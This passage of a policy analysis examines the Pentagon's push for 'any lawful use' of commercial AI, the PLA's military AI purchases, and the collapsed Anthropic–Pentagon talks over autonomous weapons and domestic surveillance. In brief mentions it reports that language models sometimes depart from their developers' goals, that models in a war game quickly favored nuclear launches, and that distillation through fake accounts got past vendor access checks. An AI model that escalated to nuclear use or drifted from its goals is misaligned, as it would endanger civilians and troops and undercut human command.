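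The race argument therefore depends on facts about each use. Michael's missile defense is a good candidate for the table in which the weapon works. No person could react in 90 seconds, and he considers the risk low because the interception happens in space. Someone would still have to show that the software can tell a warhead from a decoy. Amodei was describing the unreliable weapon when he said that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Both men could be right, because they had different weapons in mind. But a general ban on autonomous weapons covers both cases, as does a general permission for any lawful use.

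Mass domestic surveillance fits neither table well. It harms Americans, which a score for "the United States" can easily leave out, and the gain against China is hard to see. Anyone who defends it by citing competition with China would have to explain how bulk data on Americans helps against the PLA, perhaps by exposing Chinese spies, and why narrower searches would not be enough.

A weapon's unreliability doesn't by itself mean a vendor should forbid it, because the Pentagon can test the weapon and decide not to use it. A vendor's limit adds protection only if the Pentagon would otherwise misjudge the weapon. Hegseth's memo gives some grounds for that worry, since he lists testing among the obstacles to remove and wants new models in use within a month. Vendors can also misjudge, because models improve quickly and a ban that suited one model may be out of date for its successor.

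### Critics of the race framing

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticizes Hegseth for leaving out ethics altogether. Under "any lawful use", an AI system would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a higher one that requires meaningful human control. Hegseth did not cancel the department's older preference for such control, so commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. The article also notes that this was the Pentagon's third AI acceleration strategy in four years and that it resembles the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also emphasized rapid adoption of commercial models. The Pentagon's hostility to vendors' limits is more recent than its push for rapid adoption.

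Hegseth responds that the law is the right standard. In his speech, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. Michael adds that the Pentagon already has plenty of its own policies and safety tests. That reply is less convincing because the memo treats some of those tests as barriers.

Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, accept that there is a competition but worry about its effects on the people in it. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, they argue that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make an institution less tolerant of "deep evaluation, debate, and recalibration". An AI system that filters what a commander sees also shapes which options the commander considers. If the rules lag behind the technology, the software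 influences such choices by default. Annett and Giordano recommend written doctrine on where AI may inform or speed up decisions, clear responsibility for commanders, and training that teaches officers to recognize when a model's advice conflicts with their orders or ethics. These measures don't require vendors to limit the use of their models or the Pentagon to stop competing.

Doubts about the pace of the military's AI adoption are not confined to AI companies or Democrats. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the May 19 hearing, raised a similar problem with Michael. She said that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief. Some military leaders have also urged caution, according to the headline of the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes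 for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

The main reply to these critics is that delay is also dangerous. Hegseth called the Pentagon's old way of developing technology "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences" because it could take decades to turn an invention into a weapon. Some Democratic lawmakers have complained that the military is neglecting guardrails in its hurry. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 30, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Slow procurement can cost lives, but most of that delay comes from the Pentagon's own budgets, committees and approvals, and Hegseth could remove much of it without changing any vendor's usage policy.

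Critics also argue that the government's fights with American companies may help China. In a July 2026 report covered by MeriTalk, the Congressional Research Service examined how the government's disputes with Anthropic could affect American competitiveness.

### The 180-day deadline and the procurement rules

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the standard clause that Hegseth ordered, by July 8 or since. In February, Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) described the language as "not yet publicly released". The department may have sent the clause to its contracting officers without publishing it.

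The Pentagon has obtained the term anyway by negotiating with one company at a time. By March, Michael was saying that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to it. In late April, the Pentagon and Google agreed on "all lawful use" of Google's model, including for classified work, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The wording of these deals varies, and OpenAI says it kept control over its safety mechanisms. Without a public standard clause, outsiders can't easily tell what a company gave up when it accepted "any lawful use".

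In a memo dated October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued new guidance on buying AI to carry out Trump's executive order against "woke AI". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three attachments: a form for the office buying a model to choose what the vendor must disclose, standard wording for requests to vendors, and wording for contracts. Vendors must supply enough information for the Pentagon to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. Compliance with the order is mandatory, though each part of the department may adapt the wording. Harper does not mention "any lawful use". The guidance therefore addresses Hegseth's complaint about ideological tuning but not companies' usage policies.

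The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that negotiates contracts many agencies use, proposed a similar term early in 2026. Its clause would have licensed AI models for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA's June revision limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, which the law firm PilieroMazza called "a significant narrowing of government rights". The final version took effect on October 19. Where it applies, it overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

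GSA also took a different view of safeguards. Its clause requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about a significant change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it can withdraw the clause or replace it through formal rulemaking. Contractors should expect similar clauses in other kinds of federal contract, according to National Law Review.

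## China's military use of AI

The race argument depends on the claim that China is close behind in military AI and accepts no comparable restraint. Most of the public evidence for this comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its units publicly advertise for suppliers, its researchers publish papers and patents, and its newspaper frequently publishes articles about AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has collected thousands of the advertisements.

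### "Intelligentized" warfare

The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping stages. It first acquired modern vehicles, ships and aircraft (mechanization), then began linking them through networks and data (informatization). The third stage, "intelligentization", adds AI, which is supposed to analyze the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is now working on the last two stages together, as Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026).

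PLA doctrine treats information as decisive in modern war. Its planners hope to paralyze an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. They call this "system destruction warfare", and they want AI to help find the points to strike. Before an attack on Taiwan, for example, software might combine satellite images, sonar and radio signals to identify the ships that relay targeting data to the rest of an American fleet.

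Very little of this requires a fully autonomous weapon. The PLA would be more dangerous if it could find American ships sooner, even if its officers approved every strike. The US military could already use Claude for similar work, since Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis. The limits in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon don't apply to much of the competition that Chinese doctrine describes.

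### What the PLA asks for and buys

Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to sort and translate them, then read a large subset themselves. Many requests were for decision support, meaning software that gathers information and suggests options to a commander. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted to predict social unrest and political tension abroad from news, social media and business data.

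Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Only a few covered later steps, such as assessing the damage after a strike. The PLA was especially interested in detecting submarines, because American ones are harder to find than its own. Some of the requested systems were aimed at people inside China. One unit asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and another wanted software to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly its own soldiers.

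Chinese researchers are also working on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. An earlier Reuters review, carried by The Sunday Guardian, found about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognize targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help a swarm decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying aircraft. Researchers cited in the review described software that did a planning job they said would take a conventional team 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this.

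The contracts that followed such requests were mostly small. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years. The 2,090 that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 of these award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, so its buying was growing. CSET found only 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but the two samples are too different to calculate a growth rate.

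Small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. Hegseth wants a similar pace, with first demonstrations of his seven projects within six months. The PLA has bureaucratic obstacles too. Many of its requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest startups.

These records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, had no access to classified documents and do not know whether the products worked. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

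### DeepSeek and other open models

The PLA now often specifies which commercial language model it wants. The leading Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. This suits a military that keeps its networks closed. According to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026), one PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to use DeepSeek in a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A further request involved "psychological attack" and propaganda.

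DeepSeek is one of several AI models in the purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report on these records by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. Zhipu is a Beijing developer. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A project in May called for four model families that could work without internet access. Some of the work is mundane, such as drafting medical records. The committees gave no example of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real operation.

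Intelligence analysts in the PLA probably also use language models. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judged it very likely that they had drawn on American models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. In December 2024, a state-owned defense institute applied to patent a way of training a military model on intelligence reports, including those from spies and intercepted signals.

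Once a developer has released an open model, the PLA can use it without the developer's help or knowledge. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support and told the House committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer. A PLA unit can also customize and run an open model without paying its developer, so a notice that names DeepSeek shows that the military favors the model, but not that the company is working for the military.

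### The Reuters investigation and access to American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on July 31, 2026, draws on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analyzed over 60 of the papers and shared the work with Reuters, which verified the literature and found another two dozen cases. The researchers used distillation, the technique Hegseth mentioned in his speech, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. Cheung says the researchers want the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer, because reasoning is much harder to teach.

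*Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (Aaj News, 2026) describes several cases. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which does intelligence and cyber work in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts.

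Neither case shows that the PLA has acquired the abilities of a frontier model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest of the Claude 3 models. Two of the more directly military examples, a target-recognition model for simulated naval operations and an image model small enough to run on a drone, involved distillation, but the story names no American model as the teacher. Baptista relied on published research, which rarely reveals whether a unit put anything into service or how much American help improved the result. OpenAI, the Pentagon and the PLA did not respond to questions. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities into a cheaper system and does not make its user independent of frontier AI.

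The researchers' access to the models is a problem for the vendors. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. But Fox News reports that Chinese resellers openly sell access to American models, and that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fake accounts to copy its technology. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the copying. The Trump administration has separately accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make its Kimi K3 model, according to TechRadar, but Moonshot denies it.

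Keeping the PLA's researchers from using a vendor's models depends on the vendor deciding who may be a customer and then watching for suspicious use. Export controls on chips can't do this, because they don't restrict the text that a model produces. Only the company that runs the model can see thousands of related accounts asking for step-by-step reasoning. If Washington wants this protection, it needs vendors that are able and willing to refuse customers. A vendor could provide it without refusing the Pentagon, by accepting "any lawful use" from American officers while blocking resellers in China. Washington therefore has reason to value vendors' control over access, even while the Pentagon objects to vendors deciding what an approved customer may do.

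Whenever an American company sells a better model, anyone who gets past the company's checks can distill a better copy from it, which reduces the value of moving quickly. Anthropic adds that a distilled copy may lose the original's safeguards.

### Models, computing power and adoption

China comes closest to the United States in AI models. In August 2026, American experts put China six months or less behind, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). By late November, Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, put the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six, as Washington and the AI companies tried to cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Both figures are rough, and neither measures performance on military tasks.

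A lead in AI models helps a military only once it has deployed them. An unnamed defense official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If that speed became normal, American forces would keep nearly all of their vendors' lead. But if approval took six months, an American analyst might be using a model about as capable as one a Chinese analyst had downloaded that week.

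The American lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

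Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between the two countries' computing power, but wider estimates also favor the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, though. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. China's position is therefore stronger than the Horinger site alone would indicate, but it is also less secure, because Washington can try to cut off access to the rented chips.

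Running a frontier model takes far less computing power than training one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for just sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar-type and infrared signatures. The chip shortage therefore probably affects the PLA mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses.

Military adoption is the hardest of the three to compare. US forces have used Maven Smart System in war, and Pentagon staff can use commercial models through GenAI.mil. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how successfully it has adopted what it buys. The United States is probably ahead, but part of the apparent gap may exist only because the Pentagon discloses more to the public.

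The CSET researchers warn that better American models don't guarantee better military use of AI. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, they write that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is looking for incremental gains, while American defense purchasing has long moved "at a glacial pace". If the PLA mainly wants better sonar analysis and faster translation, being six or nine months behind in language models will make little difference.

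### Whether Chinese developers can refuse the PLA

The Chinese government gets much of what it wants from private companies by making military work attractive. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defense policy, it tries to open military procurement to civilian companies and universities. Registered suppliers receive subsidies and a better reputation, and one public contract can lead to more profitable, unadvertised ones. McFaul and colleagues found that 3,789 organizations bid for the PLA's AI work and 1,560 won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, but 11 of the 15 largest winners belonged to the older defense establishment.

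Chinese law gives little protection to a company that does not want military work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Federalist (2025), a conservative American outlet, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's view that the law "compels all PRC firms and entities" to help. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 adds duties to prepare in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state orders a mobilization. Neither law plainly requires a company to bid for a drone contract in ordinary circumstances. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that refused a direct request could not expect a judge to take its side, whereas Anthropic could hope for that in California.

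Some Chinese companies have put limits on military use in writing. DeepSeek's early model license prohibited all military use, but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license with no such restriction. Unitree, which makes robotic dogs, signed a 2022 pledge with several Western companies not to arm general-purpose robots. McFaul and Bresnick have since found documents in which the PLA requests Unitree's dogs, though using them for unarmed work such as patrols would not necessarily break the pledge. Neither company can do much to stop the PLA from using products that are sold openly or free to download.

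American investigators suspect closer ties between Chinese AI companies and the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This finding is a reason for Americans to be careful with the app, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek builds anything for the PLA.

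No major Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused its own military as Google did in 2018. Tarun Chhabra blames fear of the state, which is probably part of the reason. But many companies clearly want the business, and a developer of open models may never receive a request that it could refuse. The claim that China is unrestrained is largely right on this point, because the PLA does not seem to face anything like Anthropic's usage policy.

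### The PLA's distrust of its officers and its machines

The PLA also faces other kinds of restraint, some of which come from the Communist Party's worries about its own army. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values decision support partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. Xi's purges have worsened the shortage of experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. In 2022 Xi had appointed six members to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Only one remains, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

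The PLA insists in public that AI will not replace human commanders. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. The number of articles explicitly stating that a human commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the total number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. The party may also have a political reason to keep human commanders, since it can promote, watch and arrest a general but can't control a program in these ways.

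Lim counted keywords, so his numbers measure how often the newspaper uses certain phrases. He treats them as evidence of the institution's commitments, which may differ from what its officers believe or would do. Chinese defense leaders have also publicly promised human control over weapons, and Beijing has discussed the subject with Washington. These promises are about as easy to revise as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. "Unrestrained" is still an exaggeration, because the PLA has a stated position on human command, while Hegseth's January memo doesn't mention the subject.

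In dozens of Chinese-language journal articles that CSET reviewed, Chinese defense specialists described obstacles that could keep the PLA from exploiting AI, including poor data and systems that are hard to trust. PLA researchers also worry that their models could be stolen. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an enemy could reverse-engineer a military model from its outputs, and proposed ways to hide the information those outputs reveal.

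Political control can make a model less useful to a commander. The House Select Committee found that DeepSeek changes its answers to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. A model trained to treat Taiwan as Chinese territory might underestimate how fiercely the Taiwanese would resist an invasion, and officers who had seen their superiors purged might not want to correct it. The PLA could train a less censored model for its own use, but someone would have to approve which answers it could give.

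### What analysts dispute

Analysts disagree about how much American chips help the PLA. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that the Chinese military does not need them and could not rely on them. But Costello (2026), who analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records for the data company WireScreen, found that the PLA continued to acquire restricted Nvidia chips through a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China. An Nvidia spokesman told Tom's Hardware that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show. That applies to training a frontier model, but not to running a model someone else has trained, for which one laboratory wanted sixteen chips.

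Analysts also interpret the PLA's many AI experiments differently. McFaul and Bresnick think the PLA is "moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI systems". Lim describes an army that is turning to machines for advice while running out of people able to judge it. Both could be true, and the combination might be worse than either. Probasco and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on decision support could increase the risk of miscalculation, and inexperienced officers would probably rely on it most.

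Classified programs could change any of these judgements. Tenders and research papers cannot show how a system performs when an enemy jams its sensors, and public evidence cannot establish whether a PLA commander under missile attack would wait for a human to approve each shot. The PLA's results in large exercises would help answer both questions, but it has little reason to publish them.

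## Anthropic's two limits and the failed negotiation

A missile attack that leaves no time for a human decision was also a test case in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, which began in autumn 2025 and collapsed the following March. Much of the negotiation is on the public record because Anthropic sued. Emails between the main negotiators, Amodei for Anthropic and Michael for the Pentagon, came out on June 30, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its order of August 27.

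### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

The talks began over whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was some months before Hegseth's January memorandum made "any lawful use" a general requirement. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

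Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how "these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if the department preferred another vendor. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

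Press coverage made the talks more difficult. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was leaking in order to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. He found it suspicious that the stories were always about surveillance and autonomous weapons, when the two sides had discussed many other topics. Amodei complained to Michael about senior administration officials' public statements.

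On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national security grounds. Hegseth said he would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

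Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They can be partly reconciled, because a military that depends on a product whose maker it doesn't trust will look for a way to control the maker or end the dependence. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access to it would mean. But excluding the company would also end their access.

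Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour after Trump's post. The talks continued. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei to say he had seen the latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

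### Autonomous weapons and the reliability of current models

Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical". He objects to using today's models in fully autonomous weapons because he thinks their mistakes would kill American troops and civilians. He adds that such weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today", so a more reliable model would meet only part of his objection.

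He had some evidence for the claim about reliability. The court treated it as undisputed that language models sometimes depart from their developers' goals or repeat bad judgements from their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* mentions a war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly favored launching nuclear warheads. This evidence doesn't show how often a particular weapon would hit the wrong target, which the Pentagon could measure better than Anthropic. But Hegseth and Michael argued that the decision was theirs, and they don't seem to have argued that Claude was ready for the job.

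This limit could in principle affect competition with China. If the two countries fought over Taiwan, each would try to jam the other's communications, and drones that could choose their own targets would keep fighting after losing contact with their operators. But Claude is poorly suited to controlling those drones, because it runs in a data center and a drone that had lost its link could not reach it. The limit would matter more for weapons that a central computer directs, such as a missile shield or a large coordinated swarm, and Anthropic says it was willing to exempt missile defense. The limit also applied only to Anthropic's models. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable and that the department did not accept. If officials expect to need these weapons against China, they had good reason to take the offer, whatever they thought of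 the contract.

The wording of the limit was also a problem. The court's order describes a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", while Amodei's statement refers to "fully autonomous weapons". A laser that shoots down unmanned drones by itself is an autonomous weapon, but whether it is lethal is debatable. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official complained of a considerable gray area around both limits and said the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. The Internet Governance Project, which defends Anthropic's right to refuse, also calls the company's term "technically imprecise".

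### Surveillance and laws that predate AI

Amodei would object to mass domestic surveillance even if the model worked perfectly. He points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A powerful model can combine millions of these records, each of which reveals little alone, into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei told Michael that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also had a smaller technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

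Amodei is probably right about the law, but a gap in the law doesn't establish that a company should fill it. He notes that the purchases have drawn opposition from both parties in Congress, so legislators know about them and have not banned them. People who trust the legislative process could take that as a decision to allow them, at least for now, but others could answer that Congress often fails to act even when most of its members want to.

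Michael replied that surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process" (Breaking Defense) and that domestic surveillance was the job of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, not the military. He also thought Anthropic was being hypocritical, telling Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet, and that it was "sort of nuts" to deny the Pentagon the same. AI companies do collect personal data on an enormous scale and are poorly placed to criticize others for it, but they cannot use that data to arrest anyone.

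The same interview suggests a fairly innocent reason for the Pentagon's resistance. The department already uses commercially obtained data to fine-tune its AI and build intelligence profiles of how people generally behave. A broad ban on analyzing bulk data might have covered this work, even if nobody at the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans. The talks may have finally broken down over this issue. In an internal memo described by Coinlive, Amodei told his staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had proposed removing a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". The Internet Governance Project also reports that the Pentagon refused to ban the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The memo gives only Amodei's side, and he wrote it in anger, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties.

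The connection with China is much weaker here. Anthropic allows foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, so an agency could use Claude to follow a suspected Chinese agent. Mixed data is harder to handle. For example, a commercial file of phone locations around a naval base might reveal whom a Chinese agent had recruited, but nearly everyone in it would be an ordinary American. An analyst who had to leave the Americans out could miss the recruits. But a contract could allow searches that start from a named suspect and still forbid an agency to profile everyone in the file.

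### The missile-defense exchange

Michael used hypothetical attacks to try to show that Anthropic's limits were unworkable. In early December he asked whether the company, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's view say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that the reply outraged Michael. In a sworn declaration, Michael dated the conversation to December 4 and said that the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception. He told Pirate Wires that "20 people in that room could validate that it happened". A defense official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a version set in January and involving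 an intercontinental ballistic missile.

Anthropic called the story "patently false". A spokesperson said that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defense and similar uses. NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* cites a person familiar with the matter who said contract changes in December would have allowed wide use for missile and cyber defense. Amodei repeated to Hegseth on February 24 that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

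Both sides may be describing the same meeting fairly honestly. An Anthropic executive could have said "call us" about some scenario that the draft did not cover, while the draft permitted missile defense. One of Michael's emails supports the company's account of the drafts. He told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, which suggests that Amodei had proposed treating them differently. Michael had a point, because a drone that guards a base can usually attack one as well, and a commander may not know until the last moment which he will need it to do. But that is an objection to where Anthropic drew the line, and it is much less alarming than the story of a general having to phone the company during a missile attack.

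If Anthropic did propose phone calls, it was a bad idea. No supplier can promise to answer within 90 seconds, and the caller would often have to reveal classified information to explain the request. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The better remedy is to agree on categories in advance, as the drafts apparently did for missile defense, and accept that some future case will fall outside them.

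### The query about the Venezuela operation

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that involved air strikes. They used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked a Palantir executive about Claude's role. Fortune (2026) reported that the executive took the question as disapproval and passed the details to the Pentagon. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had raised the matter in a way that implied it might object, because "people were shot".

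Michael calls this the "trigger point" of the dispute. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was "trying to get classified information" and had implied that the raid might have broken its terms. In that case, he said, Anthropic could withdraw the software or add a guardrail that stopped a future operation. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not talked to the Pentagon about the use of Claude in specific operations, and had talked to industry partners about it only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

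The court's order apparently refers to the same incident. The government's record does not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's performance, law and morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Before the government imposed its penalties, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody disputes that he did. Michael's March 2 memorandum also describes the questioned use as "clearly permitted" by the terms of service. If he thought so at the time of the raid, he had little reason to fear that Anthropic would call it a violation.

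The episode still shows why limits of this kind cause suspicion. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so asking Palantir was one of the few ways to learn whether the military was following its policy. But to an officer, a supplier that asks about a secret raid looks like a security problem. A contract could have prevented the misunderstanding by naming someone with a security clearance whom Anthropic could ask and specifying what that person could disclose.

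### What the Pentagon offered

Michael said on February 26 that the military had "made some very good concessions". According to CBS News, the Pentagon was willing to acknowledge in the contract both the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own longstanding policies on autonomous weapons. It also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board.

These offers did not answer Amodei's objection to either use. He had told Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a clause acknowledging that law would not prevent it. The Pentagon can also rewrite its policies on autonomous weapons, and a contract that acknowledged those policies would probably not prevent it from changing them. A seat on the ethics board might have given Anthropic a useful way to raise concerns, but Anthropic would have been only one of the board's members.

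The Pentagon had sent new contract language the night before Michael spoke. Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei wrote to Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". A person familiar with the negotiations told CBS News that the added language worked as "escape hatches", and that the deadline left almost no time to review it properly.

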